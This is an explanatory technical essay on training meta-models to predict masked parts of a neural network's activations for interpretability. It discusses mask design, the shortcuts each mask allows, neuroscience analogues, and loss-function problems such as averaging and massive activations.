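# Masked prediction as a way to learn representations of a neural network's activations

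## What is masked prediction, and why try it on a network's activations?

Masked prediction trains a neural network on unlabelled data by hiding part of each example and having the network predict it from the rest. It has been a standard method for text since 2018. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what goes on inside trained networks, has a data problem that looks similar. Anyone with a copy of a network can record its internal numbers, called activations, in enormous quantities, but hardly anyone can say what a given batch of them means. A natural proposal is therefore to train a second network (a meta-model) to predict hidden parts of the activations of the first (the target network), in the hope that what it learns will help people understand the target. Nobody seems to have published a test of exactly this proposal on a language model, so the evidence comes from related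 work, some of it close and some fairly distant.

### A grid of vectors

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and revises these vectors through a fixed series of layers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a transformer of the same name whose smaller version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. For the sentence "my dog is hairy", ignoring the special tokens that BERT adds to every input, this version computes a grid of vectors with four columns, one per word, and 12 rows, one per layer. Each of these 48 vectors is called an activation, and together they contain 36,864 numbers.

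The rows are closely related, because a layer does not start afresh. It reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result. Write h(l, t) for the vector at layer l and position t, and u(l, t) for what layer l contributes there. Then, apart from some rescaling that differs between designs,

h(l, t) = h(l − 1, t) + u(l, t).

This running sum is the residual stream. The contribution u comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions, and then a small feedforward network (an MLP), which processes each position separately. By the upper rows, the vector in the column for "is" therefore reflects much more than that word. It can contain information from the whole sentence in BERT, but only from "my dog is" in a model that processes text from left to right, such as GPT.

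### Filling in blanks

Before BERT, language models usually learned by predicting the next word from the words before it. Devlin and colleagues wanted a network that used the words on both sides, but a multi-layer network with access to the whole sentence can find the answer in its own input. They therefore removed the answer from the input, choosing 15% of the tokens in each text at random and training the network to recover them. At each chosen position, the final vector passes through a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The loss, which training minimizes, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the original token.

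Suppose the blank falls on the last word of "my dog is hairy". A network that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.3, using natural logarithms. One that gave "hairy" a probability of 2% would get down to 3.9. No network can expect to reach zero, since "asleep" and "hungry" fit just as well, but the format does not require it to. It can divide its probability among the plausible candidates. (An activation comes from no such list of candidates, and the usual substitute, squared error, has problems of its own.)

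Masking creates a small mismatch between training and use, because the token that stands for a blank never appears when people later use the network. Devlin and colleagues therefore used that token at only 80% of the chosen positions. They put a random token at another 10% and left the original in place at the remaining 10%. Since any visible word might be wrong, the network must check each one against its surroundings rather than simply copy it.

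Filling in blanks well takes knowledge that no one has written down as labels. For example, "The trophies in the glass cabinet ___ dusty" needs a plural verb, although the nearest noun is singular. A network that gets such cases right has some internal way of tracking the subject of a sentence, and the hope is that this will help with other tasks too. For text, it largely has. Devlin and colleagues added one output layer to their pre-trained network, BERT, and trained it further on eight labelled language tasks. They compared it with GPT, which had learned by next-word prediction. The smaller version of BERT, which was the same size as GPT, scored 0.9 to 3.1 points higher on the four tasks with more than 60,000 labelled examples, and 5.8 to 10.4 points higher on the four with fewer than 10,000. Larger gains where labels are scarce are what one would want from a method meant to save labels,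 although masking does not account for the whole difference, because BERT had also trained on judging whether one sentence followed another.

### Rebuilding and its assumptions

An autoencoder is an older way to learn from unlabelled data. Its encoder compresses the input into a code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. It needs a bottleneck between the two, because otherwise the network could just copy its input to its output. Masked prediction doesn't need a bottleneck to prevent copying, because the part the network has to predict is missing from its input.

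The two objectives also favour different information. Suppose each cell in a grid records whether the text is in French and the result of a coin toss private to that cell. An autoencoder that compresses one cell at a time to a single bit does equally well whichever fact it keeps. A network that predicts the cell from its neighbours cannot predict the coin toss, so it will learn to track whether the text is in French. Masked prediction therefore picks out what the cells have in common, which is attractive for finding broad concepts but less so if the private information affects what the target network does next.

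The autoencoder that interpretability researchers use most is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It answers a specific complaint about neurons, the individual numbers in an activation: many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. An SAE tries to recover these directions. It approximates an activation x as

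x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a constant vector, the d's are directions from a learned dictionary, and each f, which is zero or positive, gives the strength of one direction. Researchers call the directions features. The dictionary is longer than the activation itself (Bricken and colleagues concentrate on 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons), so its length is no bottleneck. Sparsity does that job. The loss adds a penalty on the sum of the f's to the squared error of the reconstruction, and the penalty drives most of the f's to zero on any given input. Nothing in this needs labels, and Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations.

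An SAE assumes that concepts combine by addition and that only a few are present at a time. If the target network stores something in another form, the SAE will still return a sparse sum, and nothing in that sum will show that the assumptions failed. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They also reported that they had found no satisfactory single measure of whether an autoencoder was working. A standard SAE also treats each activation in isolation, so its loss ignores the relations between cells of the grid, whereas masked prediction learns only from those relations.

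Researchers can use probes without deciding what the basic units are. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, trained to detect one property. To build a probe for positive sentiment, a researcher collects positive and negative sentences, records the activations and fits the weights. Probes take little compute to train and are often accurate, but a researcher has to think of each property in advance and find labelled examples of it. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activation, and the target network may not use it.

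### The argument from plentiful data

Activations are much easier to collect than labels for them. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected one billion residual-stream activations from Llama 1B, a small language model, by running it on web text. To test whether their meta-model had picked up human concepts, they had 113 labelled yes-or-no tasks. The shortage of labels is hard to fix because the ideal label for an activation would be what the network is representing at that point, which nobody knows. Researchers have to use labels of the input instead, such as whether a film review is favourable.

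Text was in a comparable position before BERT, with billions of raw words but only small labelled sets, and the solution was to learn from the raw text first. Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025) make this case explicitly for activations in *Neurons to Words*. They were inspired by a 2017 experiment by Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, in which a network trained without labels on Amazon reviews turned out to contain a neuron that tracked sentiment. They planned to train a language model on another network's activations, first without labels to learn their structure, then with labels to produce descriptions. They tested this on a small network for recognising handwritten digits, using 100 images labelled by hand and 15,000 synthetic images labelled by a program. But each training sequence contained the encoded activations followed by their description, so the two phases ran together and the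 experiment doesn't separate the contribution of the unlabelled part.

One reason to be wary of the analogy with text is that activations, though unlimited in number, are not independent evidence about the world. The text and the target network's weights determine them exactly. A meta-model might reach a low loss by learning regularities of the text, which an ordinary language model has already learned, or by imitating parts of the target's computation. Neither would obviously help a person understand the network.

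### Early proposals

Something very close to masked prediction on activations came up in a forum discussion that began in 2021. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had written *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to a call for research proposals from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A reader suggested underneath it that someone should check whether machine learning could guess the activations in one set of neurons from those in another. The loss, on this proposal, would estimate the mutual information between the two sets, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. (Strictly it would give a lower bound, since a better predictor might find dependencies that a weaker one had missed.)

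The person who replied imagined that half of layer 7 explains 40% of the variance in the other half, rising towards 55% as the predictor grows, and asked what follows from that number or from having the predictor. The reader answered that if two groups of neurons share little information, one can study the first without having understood the second, so such measurements could sort a network into a hierarchy of parts. This is a real use of the loss. But the BERT analogy depends on the predictor's own internal representations being worth reading, and the reader did not claim that they would be.

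The literature on meta-models supports that further step. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* argues that since neural networks can approximate practically any function, one could learn the function from a network's weights to an interpretation of that network, though the essay allows that this may be naive. The practical obstacle is getting enough training examples, because each one is a whole trained network. Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, needed about 4,000 image classifiers to train a meta-model that reads a classifier's weights and detects hidden triggers planted by an attacker. With activations, every token of text supplies an example.

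Others had already turned from weights to activations. *Meta-Models* (2024), a paper on decoding one model's activations with another, describes an early attempt by Bills and colleagues in 2023, who put a GPT-2 neuron's activations in a prompt and had GPT-4 explain them. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) made interpretation a training objective by training a system to compress a model's activations into a short list of concepts and predict the model's behaviour from that list. They pre-trained the system on large amounts of unstructured data before teaching it to answer questions, and found that the concepts became easier to interpret with more data. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) argues that interpretability research has been slow to use deep learning for its own purposes, and that doing so reduces the problem to choosing a suitable objective. Masked prediction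 is one candidate because it needs no labels and does not assume that concepts are sparse or combine additively.

### What "useful" could mean

As with BERT, the most direct benefit would be probes that reach the same accuracy with fewer labelled examples. A more ambitious hope is that single units of the meta-model will match single concepts, so that a person could identify concepts from the units without building a probe for each. Luo and colleagues report some success of this kind with a meta-model trained to remove noise rather than to predict masked activations. On their 113 tasks, its best single units predicted the labels better than the best single SAE features did.

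A meta-model might also improve interventions. Researchers can steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations, for instance to make its text more positive. If the vector is too large, it produces activations unlike any the model produces by itself, and the text degrades. Luo and colleagues used their meta-model to move such activations back towards the normal range, which made the text more fluent at the same strength of effect. They also suggest, as future work, that a high loss might flag unusual activations. This would serve the purpose Christiano put first when explaining why interpretability matters, which is to give a clearer warning of an impending problem.

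One objection applies to all of these hopes except perhaps the last. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post, distinguishes features of the activations, which describe their statistical structure, from features of the model, which are the units its computation uses. Masked prediction learns features of the activations. Two cells may vary together only because French words tend to appear near other French words, whether or not the network uses that correlation. A commenter on the post thought its arguments were suggestive but not decisive, since a decomposition found this way could still be a large step in the right direction. The meta-model's loss can't show whether the target network uses what the meta-model has found, because the loss depends only on the statistics of the activations. Testing this requires changing what was found in the target network and checking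 whether the output changes.

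## Which activations should be hidden, and what should the predictor see?

In text, the obvious thing to hide is a word. In a grid of activations, a researcher could hide layers (rows of the grid), positions (columns), or coordinates (some of the numbers inside each vector). Each choice gives the meta-model, or predictor, a different problem, and each problem has a shortcut that reaches a low loss with little insight into the target network. Training tends to find these shortcuts, so it makes sense to work them out beforehand.

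### Hiding layers

If the predictor has to fill in layer l at position t and is given the layers on either side, it can have a low error without learning what layer l computes, which is the computation we want it to learn. Each layer only adds an update, u(l, t), to the residual stream, so a predictor that copies the layer below is wrong only by that update. If the update is a tenth as long as the stream, the squared error is 0.1², or 1%, of the stream's squared length. Averaging the layers below and above reduces the error to (u(l, t) − u(l + 1, t))/2, and the squared error to 0.5% if the two updates are equally long and at right angles.

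Updates in real networks are often small enough for this to matter. *Deja Vu* (2023) compared the stream before and after each block in the OPT family of language models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Except in the first layer, the similarity was close to 1, because the stream was much longer than what the block added to it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the length of the updates relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. This relative length dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers. From the middle onwards, the updates also tended to point in the same direction as the stream, so a predictor could improve its copy by scaling it up slightly.

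Measuring error as a share of squared length can make the predictor look better than it is, though, because part of every activation may be the same whatever the input. If that constant part made up 80% of the squared length, the same 1% error would be 5% of the part that varies. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracts each layer's average vector before comparing layers, and still finds neighbouring layers fairly similar, more so in larger models.

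One remedy is to hide several layers in a row. If the updates are at right angles and each has 10% of the stream's length, copying across ten layers leaves a squared error of 10%, ten times as much as before. Copying should eventually fail altogether, since the vectors of distant layers were almost at right angles in the vision transformers that *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) examined. Another remedy is to predict the update instead of the stream. With either remedy, a layer's output is still an exact function of the layer below. If the whole layer below is visible, the predictor can reach zero loss by imitating the layer's computation, and the imitation may be just as hard to understand as the original.

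A better mask might show the predictor only the lower layers at the same position. Attention brings in information from other positions, so the predictor could no longer calculate the hidden activations exactly. It would have to learn what the surrounding words usually contribute to a word's vector.

Some evidence suggests that an average loss would hide differences between inputs. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) gave language models relational reasoning problems with varying numbers of steps. In almost all the Pythia models tested, the updates were less similar to the existing stream when a problem took more steps, which the paper interprets as a sign of more novel computation. Copying could therefore have a low average loss but do worst on the inputs that interpretability researchers care about most.

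### Hiding positions

Hiding positions is the closest to what BERT does, but it doesn't necessarily require the predictor to learn how visible words constrain a missing one, because the target network is deterministic. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out formally that in a model that reads from left to right, the vector at a position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. If a researcher hides layer 6 in the column for "hairy" but leaves layers 1 to 5 visible in that column and the earlier ones, the visible activations fully determine the hidden vector. The target network's own sixth layer computes it from them, and a large enough meta-model can learn to copy that layer.

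Hiding the whole column, including the word's vector before the first layer, would fix this, but it turns the task into next-word prediction followed by imitation of the target. If "my dog is" is still visible, everything in the missing column depends on which token comes next. "Hairy" would give one set of vectors and "asleep" another, so there are at most as many possible answers as tokens in the vocabulary. The predictor may not even have to learn next-word prediction itself, because the target network computes its own next-word probabilities from the vector at the top of the previous column, and the predictor can get them from that vector too.

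The columns to the right of the hidden one contain traces of it, because the researcher hides the column only after the target network has processed the complete sentence. For example, if attention at the next position copies in information about the preceding word, a predictor with access to that position can recover "hairy" from the copy and calculate the rest of the hidden column. BERT also has access to the words to the right of a masked word, but it avoids this leak because the masked word is removed from the input before any computation takes place.

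Researchers could also hide all later columns, which turns the task into forecasting. Alternatively, they could run the target network twice, once on the original sentence to get the answers and once with the word replaced by a blank to get the visible activations. This prevents the leak, but if the target wasn't trained on text with blanks, its activations in the second run may be unusual.

### Hiding coordinates

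To fill in missing numbers within a vector, the predictor has to learn how the numbers are related, which may take only linear regression. Suppose the 768 numbers in an activation mostly reflect 50 underlying quantities, each of which adds a multiple of its own fixed vector. Half of the numbers are normally more than enough to solve for the 50 quantities by least squares, and the hidden half can then be calculated from those quantities. A predictor that did this would have learned roughly what principal component analysis (PCA) finds, the directions along which the data vary most.

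Suppose the activations represent thousands of concepts in superposition, with randomly scattered directions and only a few concepts active at a time. Any two coordinates are then almost uncorrelated across the data, so linear regression can predict almost nothing about the hidden ones. But a nonlinear predictor that had learned the directions could often infer from the visible half which concepts were active, and fill in the rest. The predictor's improvement over linear regression is therefore more informative than its loss. If the two do equally well, the predictor has probably found little that PCA would have missed.

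It also matters which coordinates the researcher hides. The residual stream's coordinates are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match wouldn't change what the network does (normalization complicates this a little). MLP neurons are less arbitrary, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that these neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 of them were enough to control the model's behaviour. A hidden MLP neuron is therefore more likely than a hidden residual stream coordinate to represent something specific.

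Normalization can also leak hidden values. Layer normalization, a common type, first shifts a vector so that its numbers sum to zero. If a researcher records the vector right after this shift and hides a single number, the predictor can recover it by adding up the others and changing the sign.

### Four masks for mouse brains

The most thorough comparison of masks comes from neuroscience. This is a fairly distant case, but the hidden elements are also numbers rather than words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a “universal translator” for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution*, used recordings from 39 mice performing a decision-making task. The probes targeted the same five brain regions in each mouse and recorded 26,376 neurons, about 676 per mouse. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes (its electrical pulses) in 20-millisecond bins over two-second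 trials, which gives a grid of neurons by time. Neurons correspond to coordinates and time bins to positions. Layers have no real counterpart, although brain regions also divide neurons into groups.

Earlier masked models of neural recordings, called Neural Data Transformers, hid random time bins or random patches of the grid of neurons and time bins. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this neglected the relations between neurons, so they designed four alternatives. Causal masking hides the next time step and shows only the past. Neuron masking hides randomly chosen neurons and shows all the others. Intra-region masking hides some neurons in one brain region and shows only the rest of that region. Inter-region masking hides neurons in one region and shows only the other regions. Their method, multi-task masking (MtM), picks one of the four at random for each training batch. A learned vector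 at the start of the input, called the prompt token, indicates which mask is in use. At test time, a researcher can choose the prompt token that best suits the task.

The model's output is a firing rate r for each neuron and time bin, which the loss treats as the mean of a Poisson distribution. The probability of k spikes is then

P(k) = e^(−r) r^k / k!

and the loss is −log P(k). With a rate of 0.2, for instance, the model gives 82% to no spikes and 16% to exactly one. Like BERT's softmax, this gives a probability to every possible answer, and it needs only one number per cell to do so.

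Zhang and colleagues scored the predictions in bits per spike, which measures how much better the model does than a constant guess at a neuron's average firing rate. A score of zero means the model does no better than that guess, and a negative score means it does worse. The results below are for one mouse, and every row uses the same transformer architecture. The baseline is temporal masking, which hides random time bins.

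| Mask used in training | Last 200 ms, from the past | Hidden neuron, from all others | Hidden neuron, from other regions | Hidden neuron, from its own region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal (baseline) | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.57 | −0.20 |
| Causal | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.23 | −0.36 |
| Neuron | −0.21 | 1.04 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| Inter-region | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.58 |
| Intra-region | −2.97 | −9.86 | −9.06 | 0.32 |
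| MtM, without prompt token | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| MtM, with prompt token | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

Among the models trained with a single mask, each of the four new masks gives the best score on the task that matches it. What these models learn about one relation is often useless for another. For example, neuron masking gives the best score for hidden neurons but a negative one for forecasting. The score of −9.86 for intra-region masking is probably due to a mismatch between training and testing, because that model never had several regions in its input during training. Mixing the masks doesn't lower the score much on any task and raises it on two. The prompt token makes hardly any difference.

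The benefit of MtM doesn't seem to depend on the transformer. Training LFADS, an older recurrent network, with MtM instead of temporal masking raised its average score across five mice from −0.34 to 0.65 within regions and from 0.50 to 0.76 between them. Its score for predicting a neuron from all the others barely changed (0.86 to 0.87).

The proportion of data hidden also matters. Zhang and colleagues used 30% for masks with an adjustable proportion, which favoured the temporal baseline. In a separate comparison on one recording, raising the rate for neuron masking from 10% to 60% increased its score for predictions from other regions from 0.55 to 1.10, but lowered its score on its own task from 1.41 to 1.25. One plausible reason is that when most neurons are missing, the model can't rely on the few that are most like the hidden one. In the same recording, temporal masking scored higher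 than MtM on forecasting at the 30% rate (0.88 versus 0.74), so the ordering in the table is not entirely stable.

### Better predictions, similar decoding

For interpretability, it matters more whether better predictions make other information easier to extract. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained on 34 mice, adapted the models to five new ones, and then decoded each animal's choice and whisker movement. Compared with temporal masking, MtM raised the score for prediction within regions from −0.08 to 0.85 and between regions from 0.34 to 0.96. But accuracy for choice went from 0.89 to 0.88, and the share of variance explained for whisker movement went from 0.67 to 0.68. Decoding improved when they used one brain region at a time, where knowledge of regional structure should help. Their linear decoders used the predicted firing rates as input, not the model's internal vectors, so the experiment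 gives little evidence about whether those vectors would be useful for interpretability.

They also used the trained model to measure how well each region predicts each of the others, and found, for example, that visual areas predict one another well. This is much like the forum proposal to map a network by how well some of its neurons predict others.

MtM's results were less favourable on a larger benchmark, *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026), which pre-trained models on 126 mice and tested them on 13 others, with recordings from 276 brain regions overall. MtM was best at predicting hidden neurons, scoring 0.459 bits per spike against 0.369 for a model pre-trained with temporal masking. It was worse than that model at forecasting, scoring 0.288 against 0.384. Andre and colleagues attribute MtM's strength on hidden neurons to its training, in which most steps hide neurons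 rather than time.

On the same benchmark, a form of linear regression that makes its predictions through a small number of shared components scored 0.304 on hidden neurons. This is two-thirds of MtM's score and equal to that of a transformer trained with masking on a single recording. For forecasting, a linear model that uses only past activity scored 0.253, not far behind MtM. Neuroscientists routinely run such controls. For instance, *Masked Autoencoders Learn Perception-Relevant Representations from Resting State Neural Data* (2026) compares its 768 learned features with 768 numbers from PCA. Anyone who hides coordinates in a language model should also compare their results with a linear method.

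In Andre and colleagues' comparison, the model that decoded behaviour best had trained on labelled behaviour from many mice. MtM had an average rank of 4.05 over eight decoding tasks, slightly behind a convolutional network trained on labels from a single recording (3.74). Andre and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences in rank, because the results depend on which 13 mice they held out.

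The gap was much larger for identifying a neuron's brain region from the vector that a model had learned for it. With a linear classifier and information from neighbouring neurons, MtM scored 0.159 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its masks use region labels during pre-training. Simple statistics of the intervals between spikes scored 0.355, and NuCLR, a method designed to learn the identity of neurons, scored 0.654. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MtM, which has to fit new vectors for each new animal's neurons, so a classifier trained on other animals may not transfer. Still, predicting a neuron's activity well did not guarantee a good representation of the neuron.

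More recent models differ in how they mask data. *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization* (2026) hides 90% of its data across space and time, partly to stop the model from relying on local correlations. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026) hides 50% and reports that the exact figure matters little. *RPNT* (2026) draws the rate at random so the model trains on easy and hard cases.

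### From mice to language models

The dependence on the mask probably carries over to artificial networks, since it comes from how the tasks differ, not from anything specific to mice. Researchers shouldn't expect to learn how layers relate to each other from a model trained to fill in masked positions. Mixing several masks is a sensible default, and comparing the result with copying and regression baselines takes little work.

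Masks that work for brain data may make the prediction task trivial for a language model. Andre and colleagues note that each recording gives only a partial and noisy view of the brain. The visible neurons therefore never fully determine the hidden ones, and the predictor cannot calculate them exactly. In a language model, every activation is available and nothing is random. If a researcher hides half the neurons in a layer but shows the complete layer below, the predictor can calculate the missing half exactly. The mask has to hide enough that the visible activations do not fully determine the hidden ones.

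Full observation also has advantages. With mice, it is hard to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or unpredictable neurons. A researcher studying a frozen network can reveal more of the grid and check whether the prediction improves. Neuron 300 in a frozen language model is also the same neuron on every input, so the meta-model needs no separate parameters for each recording. The identity of a recorded neuron may become unreliable over time, which is possibly why Andre and colleagues found it especially difficult to predict late parts of a recording from early ones.

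The Poisson output does not carry over to activations as easily, because it suits spike counts, which are whole numbers and usually small, and activations are continuous. *Cross-Modal Representational Knowledge Distillation for Enhanced Spike-Informed LFP Modeling* (2025) models both spikes and local field potentials, which are continuous voltages. It uses a Poisson loss for the spikes and squared error for the field potentials.

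## What goes wrong when the hidden element is a vector instead of a word?

When BERT fills in "my dog is ___", it can divide its probability between "hairy" and "asleep". But a meta-model that predicts an activation under squared error must output a single vector. If several vectors are possible, their average minimizes the expected error, and that average may not resemble any of them.

### Why squared error produces averages

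If word i has the score sᵢ, BERT's softmax gives it the probability

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

These probabilities can match any distribution q over the vocabulary, except that they can only approach zero, since a probability of exactly zero would need an infinitely low score. If each score equals log qᵢ, the exponentials equal the qᵢ, which already sum to 1. The true distribution also minimises the average loss. If word i is correct with frequency qᵢ, the average loss is −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, which exceeds its minimum by Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). This excess is never negative and is zero only when p = q.

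For squared error, let z be the hidden activation, which can vary even when the context is fixed, and let m be its average given that context (the conditional mean). For any guess g, write z − g as (z − m) + (m − g). Squaring this and averaging over z gives

E‖z − g‖² = E‖z − m‖² + ‖m − g‖² + 2(m − g)·E(z − m).

The last term is zero, because z − m averages to zero by the definition of m. The guess affects only the middle term, so the best guess is m. The remaining error is the variance of z around m, which no predictor with the same context can remove. Dinh and Vo (2026) use this split in *The JEPA Paradox in Language* to explain why predicting vectors works less well for text than for images.

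Suppose the hidden activation is u = (1, 0) with probability 0.7 and v = (0, 1) with probability 0.3. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is (0.7, 0.3), which is neither u nor v. Its squared error is 0.18 if the answer is u and 0.98 if it is v, or 0.42 on average. Always guessing u would be exactly right 70% of the time, but its expected error would be higher, at 0.6, because each miss has a squared error of 2. The best guess is also too short, with a length of 0.76, while u and v have length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.92, 0.39), which is still neither. With more alternatives, the guess shrinks further. The average of 25 equally likely vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other, has a length of only 0.2.

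### What an average keeps and loses

An average can be informative even though it is not a realistic activation. Suppose some weighted sum of an activation's numbers is 1 when the hidden word is plural and 0 when it is singular. Applying the same weights to the conditional mean gives exactly the probability that the word is plural. This holds for every property that a linear probe can read off in this way.

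A meta-model trained with squared error learns to predict the average of the possible vectors, which loses information about which properties occur together. Let one coordinate be 1 for plural words and another be 1 for nouns, with both 0 otherwise. In one context, the hidden word is equally likely to be a plural noun, (1, 1), or a singular verb, (0, 0). In another, it is equally likely to be a plural verb, (1, 0), or a singular noun, (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both, so the meta-model can minimize its loss without distinguishing the contexts. A model that predicted words with a softmax would have to distinguish them, because the likely words are different.

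Work on faster text generation gives some idea of how much this ambiguity matters in a real language model. In speculative sampling, a small draft model proposes several tokens, and the full model checks them together. In *EAGLE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a draft model to predict the full model's next activation just before the output layer, then used that layer to turn the prediction into a token. The target is a frozen language model's activation, though the task is forecasting rather than masked prediction. The prediction is difficult because the full model might sample "am" or "always" after "I", and a different activation follows each.

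With Vicuna 7B as the full model, a draft model given only activations made generation 1.9 times as fast as normal. Also giving it the token the full model had just chosen raised this to 2.8 times. A draft model that worked only with tokens reached 1.5 times. Removing the ambiguity about the chosen token therefore helped more than switching from tokens to activations. But knowing that token would help a predictor trained with any loss, so the gain doesn't measure only the harm done by averaging.

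Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EAGLE-3*, later dropped the requirement to match activations and trained the draft model to predict tokens directly. Extra training data had helped EAGLE little, which they blamed on the activation loss constraining a model meant to predict tokens. The new version trained on about eight times as much data and was about 1.4 times as fast as EAGLE-2. They also gave the draft model activations from several layers, so the improvement can't be attributed to the loss change alone. Without the activation loss, the draft model's outputs drifted far from real activations, and it did badly on the second token it proposed until Li and colleagues also trained it on its own outputs. A loss on tokens may be better for predicting tokens, but it doesn't keep the model's outputs close to the activations that an interpretability researcher wants to study.

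### A few numbers can dominate the loss

Squared error gives more weight to coordinates that vary more. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and 1,000 others each have a standard deviation of 1, the large one has a variance of 10,000 and the others total 1,000, so the large one accounts for 91% of the variance. A meta-model could predict only that coordinate and appear to explain 91% of the activation. Increasing the share of that coordinate's variance it explains from 90% to 100% would reduce the loss as much as predicting all the others perfectly.

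Real language models contain far more extreme values. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded the largest activations in 24 versions of open models while they processed 5,000 texts. They used an existing definition, which counts a number in the residual stream as a massive activation if it is larger than 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in its vector. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. The largest value, 696,320, came from Gemma3-27B-it, in a vector with a median of 31.2. Even if that vector had 5,000 other coordinates, each ten times the median, this number would account for 99.9% of its squared length.

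Peak activations are much smaller in other models. Those in the Qwen3.5 family peak in the hundreds or low thousands, and three of the four models without massive activations belong to that family. Larger models within a family usually have higher peaks, but the differences between families are much larger, so a researcher can't infer the scale of a model's activations from its parameter count.

Massive activations are misleading because they tend to be easy to predict. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they typically emerge in early layers and persist in the residual stream. A meta-model can therefore get them right by copying the layer below. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer and finds that the affected token's properties stay much the same across inputs. Since massive activations often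 occur in a fixed coordinate of the first token, a meta-model might explain most of the variance across positions just by learning that the first position is unusual.

Such a score could mean little, as results in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) suggest. In models with very large values in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components accounted for 50–90% of the variance in those layers. In models whose values grew gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, it took hundreds.

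Massive activations may also be hard to remove by changing a network's architecture. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the information they use to produce their answer. The massive activation formed again inside that channel, which the paper takes as evidence that the activation has a function. If so, a meta-model that leaves these values out may miss something the target network uses.

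### What standardizing fixes

The usual remedy is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then has a variance of 1, and in the example above the large coordinate's share of the total falls from 91% to 0.1%. This solves the problem of coordinates that are consistently larger than others.

Standardizing doesn't solve the problem of coordinates that are usually small and occasionally enormous. Suppose a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 on most tokens but takes the value 10,000 on one token in a thousand. Its overall standard deviation is about 316. After standardizing, the rare value is still about 32, while the standard deviation on ordinary tokens has shrunk to about 0.003. The meta-model could ignore what this coordinate does on 99.9% of tokens with almost no increase in its loss. Chen and colleagues describe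 the same effect in compressed models, where a few extreme values can determine the scale for all the others and leave little precision for ordinary ones.

Leaving out the first token, capping extreme values, or using a loss that grows more slowly for large errors would help with this. EAGLE's Smooth L1 loss, for instance, is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Such a loss does not remove the problem of several possible answers, though. With absolute error, the best guess for each coordinate is its median. In the example with u and v, this gives (1, 0), the more likely answer. But when (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally likely, it gives (0, 0, 0), which is not one of the possible answers.

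Standardizing also gives every coordinate equal weight, so one that later layers barely use counts as much as one they depend on. In the residual stream, the result also depends on the choice of axes, which is somewhat arbitrary. Rescaling along principal components would remove that dependence, but it would magnify the directions in which the activations vary least.

### Predicting a distribution over vectors

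A meta-model can express uncertainty about a number by predicting a normal distribution, with a centre m and a standard deviation s, instead of a single value. The loss for a true value x is then

−log p(x) = (x − m)² / (2s²) + log s + ½ log(2π).

Here p(x) is a density, meaning probability per unit of x, so its value depends on the units. If a researcher multiplies all activations by 1,000, m and s also become 1,000 times larger, so the first term stays the same but log s goes up by 6.9. For an activation of 768 numbers, the total loss rises by about 5,300, although the predictions are just as good. Densities can also exceed 1, which makes the loss negative.

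When the loss is the negative log of a probability density, it depends on the scale of the activations, so raw losses at different layers are not comparable. If the vectors at layer 20 were ten times as long as those at layer 2 but equally predictable, the loss at layer 20 would be 2.3 (ln 10) higher for every coordinate. BERT's loss doesn't have this problem, because the probability of a word has no units.

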